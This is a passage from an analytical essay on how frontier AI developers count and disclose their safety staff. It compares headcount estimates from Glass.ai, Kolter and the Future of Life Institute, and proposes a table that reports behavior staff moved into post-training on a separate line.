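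OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which replied that its safety work was "not siloed into one function." That is a fair objection to counting by team name. Anthropic also said the estimate left out people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI," so in effect it was asking for a count by main task. Its objection would be more persuasive if it had supplied that count.

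Two months later, Zico Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, which is hard to reconcile with Glass.ai's total. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined, so 200 at OpenAI would leave about 54 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. That seems too few, since Google DeepMind has a workforce of about 4,000 and took in Google's Responsible AI teams in 2024. Either Glass.ai missed many people or Kolter counted more broadly.

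Kolter counted safety staff by team name. His list included model policy, which "develops the model spec", according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). If that is accurate, by 2026 the people who wrote the rules for the model's behavior counted as safety staff, but the people in Post-Training who trained the model to follow them apparently did not.

The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, had the best chance of getting comparable numbers. The institute asked companies to list any teams focused mainly on technical safety research and give the approximate number of technical staff on each, counting each person once, by primary team. It also asked them to separate long-term research from "immediate product safety", such as training on human ratings.

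That category could include behavior work, but the rule about primary teams would exclude anyone whose primary team is now Post-Training. At the invented company, the answer would probably fall from 93 to 79 after the first move. Neither answer would include the policy researchers, because the question covers only technical staff.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in its Safety Center and described their work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). So the survey's only figure is for the kind of staff people disagree about counting as safety staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

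In its answer, OpenAI named eight subteams and projects under its safety systems and alignment leaders, including Preparedness and several kinds of interpretability. It left out the Personality and Model Behavior team and model policy. Kolter's list of OpenAI's safety teams, from that spring and within a few months of the answer, did include model policy. The survey's narrower wording probably explains that difference, and OpenAI presented its list as examples.

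| Estimate | Figure | Closest rule | Would it include behavior staff in post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman, 2024 | OpenAI, about 30 falling to 16 | Main task, for work on artificial general intelligence only | Only if they worked on future systems |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | OpenAI, 15 technical and 10 governance | Full-time teams for technical work, share of time for the rest | No |
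| Glass.ai, in Mint, March 2026 | Four developers, 373 | Main task, judged from public profiles | Some, depending on their profiles |
| Kolter, May 2026 | OpenAI, about 200 | Team name | Apparently not |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Z.ai, 10+ | Primary team | No |

Estimates of OpenAI's safety headcount range from 15 technical staff to about 200 people in total. Hiring could explain some of the difference, but most of it surely comes from counters defining safety differently. If the behavior team still has 14 members, adding them to Kolter's 200 would raise the total by 7 percent, so the definition of safety affects a company-wide figure far more than whether moved staff are counted. But those 14 may be most of the people OpenAI has working on a narrow subject such as flattery.

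### What developers have to disclose

No developer is known to publish a regular count of its safety staff, and no law appears to require one. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the most relevant provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice as background for grading, but none of the institute's 37 indicators is a staff count. This is indirect evidence about the laws, since the institute chose the indicators, partly based on what companies disclose.

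The EU's Code commits signatories to giving the people in risk roles enough staff, but a company could presumably do that without publishing a figure. Staffing still affects the institute's grades informally. The institute recommends that xAI "build a substantial safety team" but doesn't say how many people that would take.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing numbers about its own development work, but it chose measures other than safety headcount. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes measuring how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes 6 to 12 percent of its computing power to safety monitoring, depending on the task.

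Computing power may be a better measure of effort than headcount at a company where, according to Scripps News, about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering at any given time. But computing power is also hard to divide between safety and product work, since a training run that makes a model both more useful and less flattering could count as either. The share of computing power used for safety also doesn't show whether anyone is free to object to a release.

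OpenAI's outside assessors could check a headcount if the company reported one, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does not list staffing among the subjects they assess.

Outsiders can find the total number of employees more easily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a database that includes staff numbers, along with a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The postings help in applying the main-task rule because they describe duties, but they show the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, the jobs that bring products to customers. This is why the invented company measures its safety staff against research staff only.

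### Reporting moved staff on a line of their own

To be fair to both its critics and its staff, a developer should report the moved people separately and say how many there are and how they spend their time. After the first move, the invented company would publish something like this.

| Group | People | Full-time equivalents on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams under the head of safety | 79 | 79 |
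| Behavior staff in post-training | 14 | 8.4 |
| Policy researchers in other teams | 7 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 89.5 |

Readers interested in oversight could use the first line, and those interested in effort could use the total of the last column. A year later the 8.4 would fall to 4.2, and the company would have to explain why. This change to how companies report safety staff would tell outsiders more about the 2025 merger than any other, because it could reveal the drift that critics fear. Mark Chen's argument for closer integration depends on that drift not happening.

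A headcount line that covered only people who had once moved would soon lose its meaning. With a quarter of them leaving each year, about 8 of the original 14 would remain after two years, and new colleagues doing the same work would never be counted. The company can avoid this by defining the line by the work and its place in the company, as the table does.

That fix creates a harder problem. Some developers never had a separate behavior team to move, and Anthropic says its safety work is spread across all its key teams. To compare companies fairly, the line would have to cover everyone in model and product groups who does some safety work. At the invented company, if the 900 researchers outside the safety teams spent 2 percent of their time on safety work, they would add 18 full-time equivalents, more than twice what the behavior staff contribute. If managers then raised that estimate to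 4 percent, the count would rise by another 18 without anyone changing what they do.

Counting only people who spend at least a minimum share of their time on safety, such as a quarter, would limit this. The 14 and the 7 would still count after the drift to 30 percent, and the 18 would not. The minimum is arbitrary and a company could manage its numbers around it, so it should stay the same from year to year.

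Critics may also object that a company would quote the total of 100 and leave out the table. Behavior staff could instead complain that a separate line marks them as lesser safety staff. Either could happen, but both sides already pick the figure that suits them, and if the table were public, readers could look up the other figures.

The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. In a group of seven, colleagues and journalists could probably work out who had stopped doing safety work, and a researcher might feel pressure to report more safety hours than she works. To avoid this, a company could publish time shares only for groups of ten or more. It would then publish only a headcount for the seven policy researchers and would have to leave them out of the total for time.
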